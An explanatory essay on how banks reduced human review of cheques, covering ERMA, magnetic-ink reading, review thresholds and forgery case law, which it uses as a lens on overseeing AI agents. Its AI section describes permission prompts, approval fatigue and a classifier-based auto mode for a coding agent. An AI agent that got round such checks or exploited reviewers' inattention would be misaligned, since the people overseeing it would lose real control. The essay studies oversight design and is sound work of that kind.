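# How human review was reduced in payment processing, and what that suggests about the oversight of AI agents

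## What happens in a payment, and what counts as human review

Payment processing is the work that banks, card companies and clearing houses do to carry out an order to pay. They check whether the order is genuine and whether the money is there, move the money between banks, and record the result in the customers' accounts. In the United States in 1950, clerks did nearly all of this by hand. They sorted cheques into racks, entered them one by one in ledgers and compared signatures with the ones on file. Over the next seventy years or so, machines took over most of that work. People kept doing the rest, and banks later brought back a few human checks they had dropped.

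Human review means that a person looks at a particular payment or action and has the power to stop or reverse it. It is not yet settled how much human review will remain for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Some makers of agents began by having a person approve the agent's actions one at a time, and by 2026 they were handing that approval to software. Payments went through a similar change much earlier, but whether that change is any guide to the future of agents depends on which checks people actually made, and when.

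### One payment of 100 dollars

Suppose a customer in 1950 pays a shop 100 dollars by cheque, a paper order telling the customer's bank to pay the shop. The payment has six stages: the order, authorisation (the decision that it may go ahead), clearing, settlement, posting to the customer's account and, if somebody objects, a dispute. Their sequence depends on how the customer pays. A card payment is authorised early, while the customer is still at the counter. The customer's bank decides whether to pay a cheque only after the paper reaches it, so authorisation and posting happen together near the end.

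The first people to look at the cheque were the shopkeeper and the teller who took it for deposit. BankersOnline's *Business Deposit w/ Many Checks*, an answer written for bank staff, lists what an employee would inspect "in a perfect world": the date, the payer's signature, whether the amounts agree, signs of alteration, the payee's name and the endorsement (the payee's signature on the back). The question concerned a very large stack of cheques, and the phrase "in a perfect world" suggests that staff often don't get through the whole list. Today the customer may type the payment order into a banking app instead. Software checks the login and the account details, and usually no employee sees the order.

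When a customer paid by ordinary cheque, the shop took it on trust, and nobody at the customer's bank authorised it at the moment of sale. Card payments were later checked more strictly. *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007), a history of the Visa system, describes how this worked in 1968. A shop could accept a sale below a set amount, typically 50 dollars for a standard card in a general shop, without calling the bank. For a 100-dollar purchase on the same card, the shop had to telephone the bank, where a clerk searched a list of stolen cards, found the customer's page in a large binder, reviewed the balance and credit limit, and read out a code. Computers now answer such requests within seconds. They also estimate the risk of fraud, and *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, traces the use of neural networks (programs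 that learn statistical patterns from past data) for this purpose to the 1990s.

Clearing is the exchange and sorting of payment orders between banks to determine who owes what to whom. Stoyle (1953), in *Those Were the Days!*, recalls that clerks at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, a regional arm of the US central bank, originally handled each cheque eight times. They sorted it, listed it, ran it through an endorsing machine, checked for the endorsement, sorted it into a rack, checked for missorts, listed it on the letter that went out with the bundle, and listed it again for verification. Three of these steps were checks on the clearing work, and none tested whether the customer had really signed the cheque. By 1953 the department employed 530 people across its day and night shifts. Machines now read the account number from a line of magnetic ink, and banks can exchange images of cheques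 instead of the paper.

In settlement, banks transfer money to pay the debts determined in clearing. Stearns explains that the Federal Reserve could do this by debiting one bank's reserve account and crediting another's. A clerk making that entry worked from a total for many cheques, which included the 100 dollars. Today, software makes such entries under preset rules. Davidovic and Tourpe describe the outcomes as binary, meaning that a payment either meets the rules or fails.

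The most important review of a cheque took place when it reached the customer's own bank. The New York State Senate's *Process of Posting*, a section of the state's commercial code, lists the usual steps in deciding to pay: verifying a signature, making sure of the funds, stamping the cheque, entering the charge, and correcting or reversing mistakes. The section refers to "one or more" of these or other steps, so a bank need not take them all. Customers nevertheless expected their bank to verify signatures. Russell (1964), a lawyer at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, wrote in *Article 4* that people opening an account expect the bank to reject forged and altered cheques.

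Bookkeepers had little time to meet that expectation. In 1950 an experienced bookkeeper at Bank of America could post 245 accounts an hour, or one every fifteen seconds or so, according to *Banking automation*, a history from SRI, the research institute that designed the bank's first bookkeeping computer. The law also set a deadline. *The Effect of the Adoption of the Proposed Uniform Commercial Code* (Caffery, 1955) explains that under the older practice a bank had to return a bad cheque on the day it arrived, traditionally by three in the afternoon. After that the payment had reached finality, the point past which neither the payer nor the payer's bank can revoke it, so a bank that discovered a forgery at four o'clock bore the loss. During the Second World War, banks were short of staff and began to leave the work until the next day. By 1954 forty-seven states had laws permitting some form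 of this delay. In Louisiana, finality moved to midnight of the day after the bank received the cheque.

The computer that SRI designed, ERMA, did the arithmetic but took over only part of the posting. *What is ERMA?* (2023), the Computer History Museum's scan of a brochure from about 1955, follows a 19-dollar cheque through the prototype. An operator keyed in the amount and dropped the cheque into a reader. The machine looked up the balance, any order to stop payment and any hold on the funds. If any of these prevented payment, a warning light came on and the machine rejected the entry, though the operator could press an "Override" key and pay the cheque anyway. The cheque then went back to the branch, where staff still checked the signature. Banks later stopped comparing signatures on most small cheques.

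The customer was the last person to check a payment, and could complain about a wrong one after getting a monthly statement. This stage has changed least. According to a US government advice page, *My bookkeeper handled all of my business's deposits*, the account holder is responsible for reviewing statements and reporting fraud, even where the bank has paid a cheque with a forged endorsement. Wisconsin's commercial code also has a section on the customer's duty to discover and report forged signatures. A bank's software may raise an alert sooner, but the customer is often the only one who knows whether the payment order was genuine.

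### Four questions and five forms of review

The Boston clerk looking for missorts, the bookkeeper with a signature card and the customer with a statement all looked at the same 100-dollar payment, but they were doing very different things. Human review takes five forms, which differ in who looks, what share of the items that person sees, whether this happens before or after the payment is final, and what power the person has to stop it.

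| Form | Who looks | Share of items | Timing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of every item | Clerk or bookkeeper | All | Before finality | Refuse or return the payment |
| Inspection above a threshold | Clerk or telephone authoriser | Items over a set amount | Before finality | Refuse the payment |
| Handling of exceptions | Operator or specialist | Items that software rejects or flags | Usually before finality | Release, correct or refuse |
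| Sampling | Supervisor or inspector | A small fraction, often random | Before or after finality | Refuse if early; otherwise seek a reversal |
| Review after the event | Customer or auditor | Whatever the statement or audit covers | Usually after finality | Dispute the payment or report it |

Several forms of human review can apply to one payment. Under the ERMA scheme, an operator handled the exceptions, branch staff were responsible for the signatures, and the customer could check the statement at the end of the month. A claim that "review declined" is incomplete unless it specifies which form, because a bank can stop inspecting every signature and hire more people to handle exceptions in the same year.

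A reviewer can do less once a payment is final. A clerk who spots a forged signature in time returns the cheque, and the money stays in the account. A customer who spots it three weeks later may get the money back from the bank, but the thief has been paid by then, so the dispute is mostly about who bears the loss. An auditor who can only report the item to someone with the power to act may be able to do even less.

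Sampling protects individual payments poorly. An inspector who checks one cheque in a hundred at random has a 1 percent chance of seeing any particular forgery. If a forger passes ten cheques, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10 percent; for a hundred cheques it is about 63 percent. Sampling is still useful for measuring how well the rest of the process works and for exposing a fraud that goes on long enough.

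A job can meet the conditions in all four questions and still not be human review, because review requires that somebody look. Suppose a clerk has to press "approve" for each payment to proceed, and a new payment arrives every two seconds. A person is present, handles every item, acts before finality and has the power to refuse, so the job formally matches the strictest form in the table, but the clerk has no time to read. Shops in 1968 had a milder version of this problem. Card rules required merchants to compare the signature on the card with the one on the sales slip, but Stearns remarks that few did. We therefore can't tell from the rule alone whether a step is review. A better test is to plant bad items among the good ones and count how often the person stops them.

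### AI agents and permission prompts

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer in text like a chatbot. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can read and change the files in a software project and run commands on the user's computer. Davidovic and Tourpe give an example from payments, an agent that watches the gas level in a household tank, finds the cheapest supplier and arranges a refill. In a permission prompt, the agent asks a person to approve one action before carrying it out. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, under which Claude Code asked before every file change and every command. Mboizi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that it could generally read files without asking.

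The prompt is therefore a form of inspection above a threshold, with the threshold set by the kind of action instead of the amount of money. A person can refuse any action above the threshold before it happens. An agent's actions can also become final, roughly as payments do. A programmer can often undo an edit to a file, but cannot take back a password that the agent has sent to a stranger. In Louisiana, the midnight deadline set when a cheque payment became irreversible. No statute does this for an agent's actions, so the person at the prompt has to work it out case by case.

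Prompts also have the problem of the clerk with two seconds. People who must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless, become less attentive, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The company later tried the planted-item test on paid testers, who stopped a dangerous command about one time in seven, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement at the time, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a prompt amounts to review.

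Auto mode, which replaces manual approval of an agent's actions, is a form of exception handling. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who built a prototype that sent only sensitive actions to a person, then shelved it when the company released its own version. In that version, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, checks what the agent is about to do. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The process resembles the ERMA operator's warning light, except that a blocked action often goes back to the agent, whereas a blocked cheque went straight to a person.

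### The erosion claim

The erosion claim is that human review of AI agents will shrink for the same reasons, and in the same order, as it did in payments. The possible reasons are volume, cost, changes in the law and the effect of particular incidents. In the simplest version of the order, people first review every item, then only items above a threshold, and finally only exceptions. The claim could be wrong about the reasons, the order or whether review keeps shrinking. Review of agents might shrink because automated checks turn out to be better than people, with cost playing little part. It might also skip a step, or a bad accident might bring it back. The claim also leaves open whether less human review would do any harm, since a good classifier may catch more problems than a tired person does.

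"Full automation" overstates what happened in payments. Bank staff still handle exceptions, the items that the automatic process cannot finish or has flagged, and investigate suspicious orders. Even the brochure for ERMA, whose publisher had every reason to play down the labour, listed nine operators and clerks for 50,000 accounts, not counting the branch employees who dealt with the signatures. A forecast that people will stop reviewing AI agents' actions altogether would go further than anything the banks did.

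## Cheques: from reading every one to reading only the large ones

American banks in the early 1950s were running short of people to read cheques. Stanford Research Institute's *A Machine to Perform the Bookkeeping of Checking Accounts* (2023), a museum scan of papers from the ERMA project, includes a chapter of *Waves of Change*, James McKenney's history of business computing. According to McKenney, Americans were writing eight billion cheques a year by 1952, or 28 million every business day, twice as many as in 1943. A typical cheque passed through more than two banks and took over two days to clear, so about 69 million were in transit at any time. Clerks sorted each cheque by hand and entered it on an adding machine at least six times, unless the payer and payee used the same bank.

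Bank of America, then the largest bank in the world, was gaining about 23,000 cheque accounts a month. According to SRI, an experienced bookkeeper could post about 2,000 accounts a day. If every account had needed posting every day, the new accounts alone would have required another dozen bookkeepers each month. Many accounts had no activity on a given day, so the true number was smaller, but the bank also had to replace bookkeepers who left. Most bookkeepers were women between 18 and 24, who by custom quit when they married, and the work was dull. In some places, McKenney writes, turnover reached 100 percent a year. *The development of the ERMA banking system* (Fisher and McKenney, 1993) treats both the loss of bookkeepers and the number of cheques as part of the crisis.

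Customers noticed the problem mainly because most banks closed by two in the afternoon, so that staff could total the day's cheques in time to catch overdrafts and stop-payment orders.

Bookkeepers at this time had to read signatures. Many cheques carried no account number, and banks kept their accounts in alphabetical order, so bookkeepers used the signature to find the account to charge as well as to check that the customer had agreed to pay. Burnett, an adviser at BankersOnline, worked in the 1960s at a bank that still had no account numbers, and more than half of its personal customers had no printed name on their cheques. "We literally posted and paid based on signatures," he recalls.

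### What ERMA could read

The engineers at SRI saw that this system would be hard to mechanise. Every new account disturbed the alphabetical order, and because blank cheques did not identify a customer, people lent them to friends. SRI persuaded the bank to give each account a number and print it on the customer's cheques, so that new accounts went at the end of the list. McKenney describes this as a choice between customers' habits and the machine's requirements. The bank quickly agreed to the numbers, though it had to warn customers to stop sharing their cheques.

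The machine still needed a way to read the number. SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking* explains that optical scanners did well in the laboratory but failed too often once bank stamps and endorsements covered the print. The engineers turned to an ink containing iron oxide. The reader magnetises the ink and then moves the cheque under a magnetic head, much as a tape recorder plays a tape. Ordinary stamp ink contains no iron oxide, so it doesn't affect the reading. Each digit has a slightly unusual shape that produces a distinct electrical wave. The circuits sample this wave at eighteen points, compare it with the wave expected for each digit, and choose the closest match. The method, called magnetic ink character recognition (MICR), is the origin of the blocky numbers still printed along the bottom of cheques.

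A badly printed digit may match two patterns almost equally well. The engineers could set how close the second-best match had to come to the best for the machine to reject a cheque. At a setting of 90 percent, a second match that scored at least 90 percent of the best score sent the cheque to a separate pocket for a person to handle. Lowering the setting produced fewer misread numbers but more work for people. In tests on traveller's cheques, the prototype rejected fewer than 1 in 100 and misread fewer than 1 in 100,000. Stanford Research Institute thought this perhaps fifty times better than a person could do, though the comparison covers only reading printed digits, not spotting forged signatures.

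The prototype read only the account number, from a bar code on the back of the cheque. General Electric won the contract to manufacture the machines, but Spicer (2023) writes in *ERMA Can Do It!* that it could reuse little, if any, of the prototype. The company's first production system reached the bank in 1959.

A staff guide from 1963, included in the scan of *What is ERMA?*, follows a 55-dollar cheque through the production system. The blank cheque already had two numbers in magnetic ink, one for the bank and one for the branch and account. After the cheque was deposited, a branch employee read the handwritten amount and typed it on a machine that added it to the line in magnetic ink. A further code marked deposits, so that the computer would add the money instead of subtracting it. The computer could read the bank, account and amount from the magnetic ink, but a person had to read the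 amount first.

Branch staff tied the cheques into batches of up to 150, each with a card showing the total, and messengers drove them to an ERMA centre in the evening. Mail clerks removed staples and turned round any cheques that were upside down. The sorting machines read 750 cheques a minute, and the computer listed any batch that did not balance. Reconcilers then looked for the mistake with an adding machine and a pencil. During the night the computer posted about 550 accounts a minute, and by morning the cheques were on their way back to the branches, sorted by account.

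"ERMA can't read handwriting," the guide told new staff. The computer could not read the signature, the payee's name, the date, a handwritten endorsement or the amount in words, so it could not detect a cheque made out for fifty dollars in words and 500 in figures. It could detect an overdraft or a stopped cheque, because that information was in its own records. But a stolen blank cheque already had the right numbers printed on it. If the thief signed the customer's name and the account held enough money, the computer would process the cheque like a genuine one.

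The system succeeded at bookkeeping. By June 1961 thirteen centres were handling 2.3 million cheque accounts, and McKenney reports that the bank had eliminated the jobs of 2,332 bookkeepers. *ERMA*, a conference abstract by Pantelidou, puts the figure at 2,500, most of them women. The centres themselves needed more than 600 people by 1963. In 1960 the bank estimated that ERMA would cost 9.8 million dollars to run in 1963, compared with 15.9 million for the same work by hand. Other banks could follow because the American Bankers Association, the industry's trade body, had adopted magnetic ink as its standard.

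### Whether banks decided to stop reading signatures

Signature reading continued, at least for a while, after the bookkeepers who had done it lost their jobs, because branch staff kept that task. Potter (2002), in *Customer Authentication*, a history of signature checking by the head of a fraud-prevention firm, writes that most banks were still comparing signatures on nearly all cheques about thirty years earlier. That would be around 1972, more than ten years after Bank of America finished installing ERMA.

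ERMA immediately changed the order of the work. A bookkeeper working from signatures had to look at the signature before charging the account. Under ERMA, the computer charged the account overnight and somebody at the branch looked at the signature the next day. If it was forged, the branch had to return the cheque and reverse the entry. A midnight deadline like Louisiana's still left time to do this, so looking at the signature was still a real check.

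To save money, most banks later stopped checking every signature. Potter describes cheque use growing from the late 1970s into the 1990s as consumers paid more of their bills by cheque. Banks moved signature checking from the branches to central processing offices, where specialists could do it faster. Meanwhile, the average value of a cheque was falling. Banks found it "cost prohibitive" to compare every signature and began to concentrate on the riskiest cheques.

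Towle (2016), writing in a Kansas bankers' magazine, puts the change somewhat later. He recalls that thirty years before he wrote, so about 1986, banks filed all cheques by signature and could detect forgeries as they did so. By 2016 few banks, if any, looked at every signature. Both dates are rough recollections by people in the business, and thousands of separate banks need not have stopped in the same year.

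Banks stopped checking every signature on purpose, but they could do so only because automation had already separated that check from the bookkeeping. In a bank like Burnett's, a bookkeeper had to read the signature to post the cheque, so ordinary bookkeeping gave the bank some protection against forgery. Once customers were identified by account number, reading the signature became a separate task with its own wage bill, and the books would balance whether or not anybody did it. This explanation is an inference from the order of events, but it fits the long gap between ERMA and the end of universal signature checking better than a single decision or an oversight would.

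People still examined some cheques. Potter cites a survey from 2000 in which every bank with more than 50 billion dollars in assets, and 58 percent of those with between 5 and 50 billion, used purchased software to support signature checking. The software picked out suspicious cheques, and employees then examined them more thoroughly than the old bookkeepers had, checking the colour of the paper, the typeface and the position of the company logo as well as the signature. Most cheques never reached these employees, but a forged one that did may have been more likely to be caught than it would have been in 1950.

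### When a look is worth its cost

The simplest way to choose which cheques to examine is by size. Banks set a review threshold, an amount below which no person looks at the cheque. Towle mentions banks that examine only cheques above 5,000 dollars and others that start at 25,000. The Federal Reserve has treated this as normal practice. Its rule on substitute cheques (paper copies made from electronic images), quoted in JurisPro's *Check Fraud and Check 21's Indemnity Provision*, gives the example of a cheque too small for the bank to have examined under its own policy.

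The threshold comes from comparing the cost of having a person examine a cheque with the loss this is expected to prevent. Let *a* be the amount of the cheque, *c* the cost of examining it, *p* the chance that it is forged, and *d* the chance that the examiner detects a forgery if there is one. Let *s* be the share of the loss that the bank bears, which may be less than all of it.

If the cheque is forged and the employee catches it, the bank saves *s* × *a*. The chance of both things happening is *p* × *d*. On average, then, a look saves the bank *s* × *p* × *d* × *a*, and it is worth paying for when

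*s* × *p* × *d* × *a* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *s* × *p* × *d* gives the size of cheque at which looking begins to pay:

*a* > *c* / (*s* × *p* × *d*).

The right-hand side is the review threshold.

In an invented example, suppose that examining a cheque costs 25 cents, the pay for thirty seconds' work at 30 dollars an hour. Suppose also that one cheque in 10,000 is forged, examination catches half the forgeries, and the bank bears the full loss. The threshold is then 0.25 / (1 × 0.0001 × 0.5), or 5,000 dollars. Examining a 100-dollar cheque would cost 25 cents and save half a cent on average. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

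| Illustrative case | Threshold |
|---|---|
| *c* = 0.25 dollars, *p* = 1 in 10,000, *d* = 0.5, *s* = 1 | 5,000 dollars |
| The bank bears only half the loss (*s* = 0.5) | 10,000 dollars |
| A look catches only a quarter of forgeries (*d* = 0.25) | 10,000 dollars |
| A look costs 5 cents (*c* = 0.05 dollars) | 1,000 dollars |
| One cheque in 100 is forged (*p* = 0.01) | 50 dollars |

The first result happens to equal one of the limits Towle mentions, but this does not show that any bank used the formula. Towle himself argues more loosely that checking a few large cheques each day costs little, and that catching one large forgery can pay for the work.

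National figures suggest why banks stopped examining every cheque. Potter puts cheque fraud in 2000 at 2.2 billion dollars, including 1.5 billion in losses that banks avoided, and gives an estimate of about 50 billion paper payments a year. Attempted fraud therefore averaged between four and five cents per payment. Even if reviewers had caught every fraud, examining all the payments at the hypothetical price of 25 cents each would have cost 12.5 billion dollars, several times the value of the fraud.

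When checking a signature takes less work, a bank can lower the value above which it inspects cheques. American Banker's *Using Images to Stop Fraud at Teller Window* describes a system at Wachovia and Bank of America that let a teller compare the signature on a cheque with those on the customer's recent ones, without going to a signature card. Software can reduce the work further. CU Times' *How to Address Signature Fraud Problems and Combat the Ongoing Check Fraud* (2007) claims that automatic signature checking allows a bank to lower its threshold or even inspect every cheque. The article reads like a sales pitch, but the reasoning is sound. However, if software inspects every cheque, the bank regains its old coverage but not human review.

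Software also helps people by changing which cheques they see. In the last row of the table, one cheque in 100 is forged, which might be true of a pile that software has already marked as suspicious. It would be worth examining any cheque over 50 dollars in that pile, while a 4,000-dollar cheque that the software had not marked would go through unread. A threshold based only on the amount is therefore fairly crude, and a bank with good software has reason to use both the amount and the software's assessment.

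### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats the chance of forgery as fixed, but forgers can respond to what banks do. Towle writes that criminals have realised how few signatures banks examine and "have become bolder", to the point of making cheques on which the printed name has nothing to do with the account. A forger who learns that the limit is 5,000 dollars will write cheques for 4,900. Suppose this raises the rate of forgery just below the limit to 1 in 1,000. The formula's threshold for those cheques then falls to 500 dollars, but if the bank lowers its limit to 500 and the forger finds out, the next cheques will be for 490. A bank can make this harder by keeping its limit secret or by examining a few smaller cheques at random.

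The formula also treats each cheque separately, so it undervalues examining small cheques when forgeries are repeated. If a forger writes thirty 400-dollar cheques on one account, and the bank stops the rest as soon as it catches one, catching one at random saves that cheque and, on average, half of the other twenty-nine, or about 6,200 dollars altogether. At the first row's values, the formula gives an average saving of 2 cents for examining a random 400-dollar cheque. If all forgeries came in such runs, the average saving would be 31 cents, which is more than the 25 cents the examination costs.

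Even so, examining every 400-dollar cheque would waste money. If one in 10,000 is forged, the average loss is only 4 cents per cheque, while each examination costs 25 cents. The first few checks are the most valuable because any of them may end a long run of forgeries. Small forgeries are therefore a good reason to examine a sample of cheques, but not every one. The case for sampling is weaker if the customer reads the monthly statement and ends the run anyway.

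The chance of detection also varies. Potter stresses that comparing signatures takes practice and diligence, and a person who spends thirty seconds on a cheque will presumably catch more forgeries than one who spends three. Slower looks cost more, so *c* and *d* tend to rise together. A bank that hurries its staff to save money may make each look cheaper but much less useful.

The remaining figure is the bank's share of the loss, which depends on the law. Under a rule dating from the English case of *Price v. Neal* in 1762, a bank that pays a cheque on which the customer's signature was forged normally bears the loss. Burnett notes that changes to the US commercial code have since given banks some relief when they can show that the customer made the forgery easier, for instance by leaving a business chequebook where anyone could take it. In Potter's example, a customer leaves a signature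 stamp unsecured, and somebody steals it and uses it on cheques. A court could make the customer bear the whole loss even though the bank never looked at the signature.

Shifting losses to customers raises the threshold without making forgery any less harmful. In the second row of the table, the bank bears half the loss and examines only cheques above 10,000 dollars. If an 8,000-dollar cheque is forged, the customer loses 4,000 dollars, which the bank leaves out of its calculation. Examining a cheque of that size costs 25 cents and saves the bank and customer together 40 cents on average, so it is worth doing. But the bank's share of that saving is only 20 cents, so it has no financial reason to examine the cheque.

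## How the law stopped requiring banks to look

The bank's share of a forgery loss, which helps set its review threshold, depends on a rule from the 1762 English case *Price v. Neal*. Price had paid two bills of exchange (written orders to pay, such as cheques) and then learned that the signatures were forged. He sued Neal, who had taken the bills honestly, to get his money back. Lord Mansfield ruled against him because he should have checked the handwriting before he paid. American courts applied the same reasoning to banks, holding that a bank must know its customer's signature.

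The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states enact with or without changes, kept this rule. It also gave banks two defences, which *Banks and Their Customers under the Revisions to Uniform Commercial Code* (Ellis and Dow, 1991) explains. The customer bore the loss if their carelessness had helped the forger, for instance through poor supervision of a bookkeeper. The customer could also bear the loss if they did not read the monthly statement and the forger struck again. In either case, the customer could put the entire loss back on the bank by proving that it had failed to use ordinary care, the standard of conduct the code expected of it.

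This all-or-nothing rule made ordinary care the central issue in many forgery cases. Typically an employer had failed to notice a bookkeeper forging cheques for months and could hardly deny being careless, so the employer's best hope was to show that the bank had been careless too. The code did not define ordinary care, but a bank that followed "general banking usage" was presumed to have used it unless the customer showed that the usage was unreasonable, arbitrary or unfair. By the 1980s many banks no longer looked at cheques for small amounts, and courts had to decide whether such a common practice could be careless.

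### Whether a bank may leave small cheques unread

Western Bank in Oregon had concluded that checking signatures was a waste of money, since it cost about 200,000 dollars a year and turned up few forgeries. So its computer in Portland paid every cheque under 5,000 dollars without human review, unless there was a hold or a stop-payment order. In the autumn of 1980 the bookkeeper of the Medford Irrigation District forged the manager's name on several cheques, and the bank paid them. For the purposes of the ruling, the district conceded that it had neither supervised the bookkeeper nor reviewed its bank statements.

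In *Medford Irr. Dist. v. Western Bank* (1984), the Oregon Court of Appeals ruled against a bank that had no procedure for finding forged signatures on cheques under 5,000 dollars. The court held that whatever procedure a bank used must "reasonably relate to the detection of unauthorized signatures", though it did not order banks to compare signatures by eye. It accepted that Western Bank's practice might be a prudent business decision and that most banks might do the same, but it found that neither point satisfied the bank's duty to pay only on the customer's authority.

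Western Bank also argued that inspecting the cheques would have made no difference. One of its officers had examined the forgeries and thought them too good for a reviewer to catch. The court held that a careless bank was strictly liable for the forged cheques, so it did not matter whether a reviewer would have caught them. The ruling gave banks a reason to keep some kind of inspection even if it caught very little.

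The same dispute soon arose in Illinois. Lorine Daniels became the bookkeeper of the Wilder Binding Company in December 1983, and by the end of the following June she had forged a company officer's signature on 42 cheques payable to herself. The cheques totalled 25,254.78 dollars. Each was for less than 1,000 dollars, the review threshold at the company's bank, Oak Park Trust and Savings, so nobody there compared the signatures. The bank returned the forged cheques with the monthly statements, but Daniels was the employee who went through the statements. After the company's comptroller found the forgeries in July, the bank refunded 5,624.78 dollars and refused to refund the remaining 19,630 dollars.

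The Appellate Court of Illinois, in *Wilder Binding Co. v. Oak Park Trust & Savings Bank* (1988), followed Medford and found the bank careless as a matter of law, which left nothing for a trial to decide. The majority reasoned that a bank has an absolute duty not to pay on a forged signature, and that using a sorting machine that does not examine signatures does nothing to meet that duty. It was therefore irrelevant that other banks used the same machines. A bank could compare every signature, check some at random, or let the machine pay and absorb the loss from the occasional forgery. But it could not save the wages of the people who used to check signatures and then charge the forgeries to customers.

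Presiding Justice Jiganti, in dissent, thought the majority had skipped the real question, the meaning of ordinary care. The drafters of the code had left the term open so that banks could change their methods. In negligence law, whether a precaution is reasonable depends partly on its cost, so a court should consider how cheaply computers handled an enormous number of cheques, nearly all of them good. But he did not think banks should be free to set their own standard. A jury or trial judge could still find a practice careless even if every local bank followed it.

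The majority and Jiganti disagreed about whether savings can excuse a procedure that will never find a forgery. The majority's rule is clear, but a bank could satisfy it with a token effort, since reading even one small cheque in a thousand would be a procedure. Jiganti's approach lets a court consider whether more reading would be worthwhile, but it requires a trial, where the best evidence of what is reasonable is likely to come from other banks with the same interest in saving money.

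In *Wilder Binding v. Oak Pk. Tr. & Sav. Bk* (1990), the Supreme Court of Illinois sent the case back for trial on whether the bank's practice matched general banking usage. It did not decide that the bank had been careful. A bank officer had sworn that at least four other banks in the Chicago area followed the same practice. He also said that his own bank processed 8,000 to 11,000 cheques a day, and that five full-time employees and some part-timers verified the signatures on the 650 to 750 that were for more than 1,000 dollars.

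Justice Calvo, dissenting with one colleague, calculated that the bank never reviewed about 93 percent of its cheques. He thought every cheque should have some chance of being examined, though he did not want the bank to read them all. As an example, he cited a Rhode Island bank that had won a similar case in 1988. It examined every signature on cheques over 1,000 dollars, any cheque between 100 and 1,000 dollars that looked suspicious, and a random 1 percent of the others in that range. Even this bank did not routinely examine cheques under 100 dollars.

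Random checks at that rate would probably have missed Daniels. If all 42 of her cheques were for more than 100 dollars and none looked suspicious, the chance that an employee would examine at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>42</sup>, or about 34 percent, and the employee would then have to recognise the forgery. But a one-in-three chance of examination is much better than none, and random checks would have taken only about 1 percent of the labour of reading every cheque in that range.

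### A bank that looked at every cheque

A New York case from the same period shows that checking every signature did not protect a bank either. Juanita Johnson, an assistant bookkeeper at the Putnam Rolling Ladder Company, forged 37 cheques worth 48,094 dollars in 1980. Like Daniels, she was responsible for checking the bank statements. The company's bank, Manufacturers Hanover Trust, had a clerk compare every cheque with the signature card. The New York Court of Appeals, in *Putnam Rolling Ladder Co. v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust Co.* (1989), recorded that one clerk checked about 4,200 cheques in a four-hour shift, spending at most four seconds on each.

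The New York bank reviewed every cheque, which works out at an average of 3.4 seconds each. The Illinois bank, in Oak Park, examined only a small share of its cheques. If the five full-time employees there had done all the verifying themselves, each would have had about 140 cheques a day, or more than three minutes per cheque in an eight-hour day, which could have been enough for a proper examination.

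The trial judge found that the New York clerks had no realistic chance of detecting forgeries. Direct evidence of this came from five of Putnam's cheques that the bank had paid during the same months with only one signature, although the company's instructions required two. A missing signature is far easier to notice than a forged one. The Court of Appeals agreed that the company had proved a lack of ordinary care, and made the bank bear the whole loss, less what Johnson had repaid. The bank might have done better with evidence that other banks worked at the same speed, but it offered none, and the court held that the bank was responsible for producing it.

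The trial judge had split the loss in half because both sides were careless. The higher court rejected this too, reasoning that the code was meant to make results predictable and that weighing each side's fault would make them less so. But results were already hard to predict by then. An Oregon bank had been held liable for leaving small cheques unread, a Rhode Island bank had successfully defended a mixture of thresholds and sampling, and the Illinois courts disagreed about whether the question needed a trial.

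### The 1990 definition of ordinary care

The American Law Institute and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which draft the code, responded by revising it in 1990. The National Consumer Law Center's *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking* reprints the new definition of ordinary care. For businesses in general, ordinary care means following the reasonable commercial standards of their trade in their area. For a bank that processes cheques by automated means, those standards do not require it to examine a cheque, provided that skipping the examination does not break the bank's own prescribed procedures and that those procedures "do not vary unreasonably from general banking usage".

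In the official comments, which explain the text, the drafters acknowledged that courts had divided on the subject. In one comment, which NCLC reprints, they rejected decisions that treated a failure to examine signatures by eye as automatically negligent, as Medford had done in practice. They argued that banks had automated to handle a great volume of cheques at a lower cost to all customers, and that a bank should not have to share a loss solely because it had automated when the customer had failed to read the statement. In another comment, they preserved the customer's right to prove that a bank's procedures were unreasonable, arbitrary or unfair.

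Ellis and Dow read the definition as freeing banks from any duty to examine even large cheques, which seems too strong. They report that banks commonly checked signatures above some amount, and if most banks in an area do so, a bank that examines none may be departing unreasonably from general usage. Their worry applies better to the future, because the duty depends on what other banks do. If all banks raised their thresholds, the standard of ordinary care would tend to fall. A customer could still challenge the practice as unreasonable, but would have to argue against what the whole industry does.

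Failing to meet the condition about a bank's own procedures can be expensive, as a New Jersey case shows. In 1989 and 1990, a computer consultant named Rupert Warburton forged fourteen cheques on the account of New Jersey Steel, totalling 571,931.90 dollars. He and the company used the same bank, which had a written policy that two tellers must initial any cheque over 10,000 dollars. All fourteen cheques were above that amount, and none had the initials. Tellers also failed to notice that the account numbers in the endorsements did not belong to the named payees.

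In *New Jersey Steel Corporation v. Rupert Warburton* (1995), the New Jersey Supreme Court applied the older code and held the bank liable, although the company had never properly examined its bank statements. The court stressed that the bank's duty to inspect endorsements came from the bank's own policies, and that the ruling did not impose this duty on all banks. The 1990 definition leaves room for a similar argument. A bank that promises thorough inspection and does not carry it out may be worse off in court than one that promises very little, which gives banks a reason to promise less.

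The revision also replaced the all-or-nothing rule with comparative fault. If both sides were careless, a court divides the loss according to how much each one's failure contributed to it. This reduces what a careless customer can win, though it looks fairer than making the bank pay everything. Suppose a customer disputes 10,000 dollars, has an even chance of proving the bank careless, and would spend 4,000 dollars on the case. Under the old rule, the suit is worth 5,000 dollars on average, so it is barely worth bringing. Under comparative fault, if a court would assign the bank 40 percent of the blame, the average falls to 2,000 dollars and the customer does better to give up. The new definition of ordinary care also lowers the customer's chance of proving the bank careless.

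### What customers had to check

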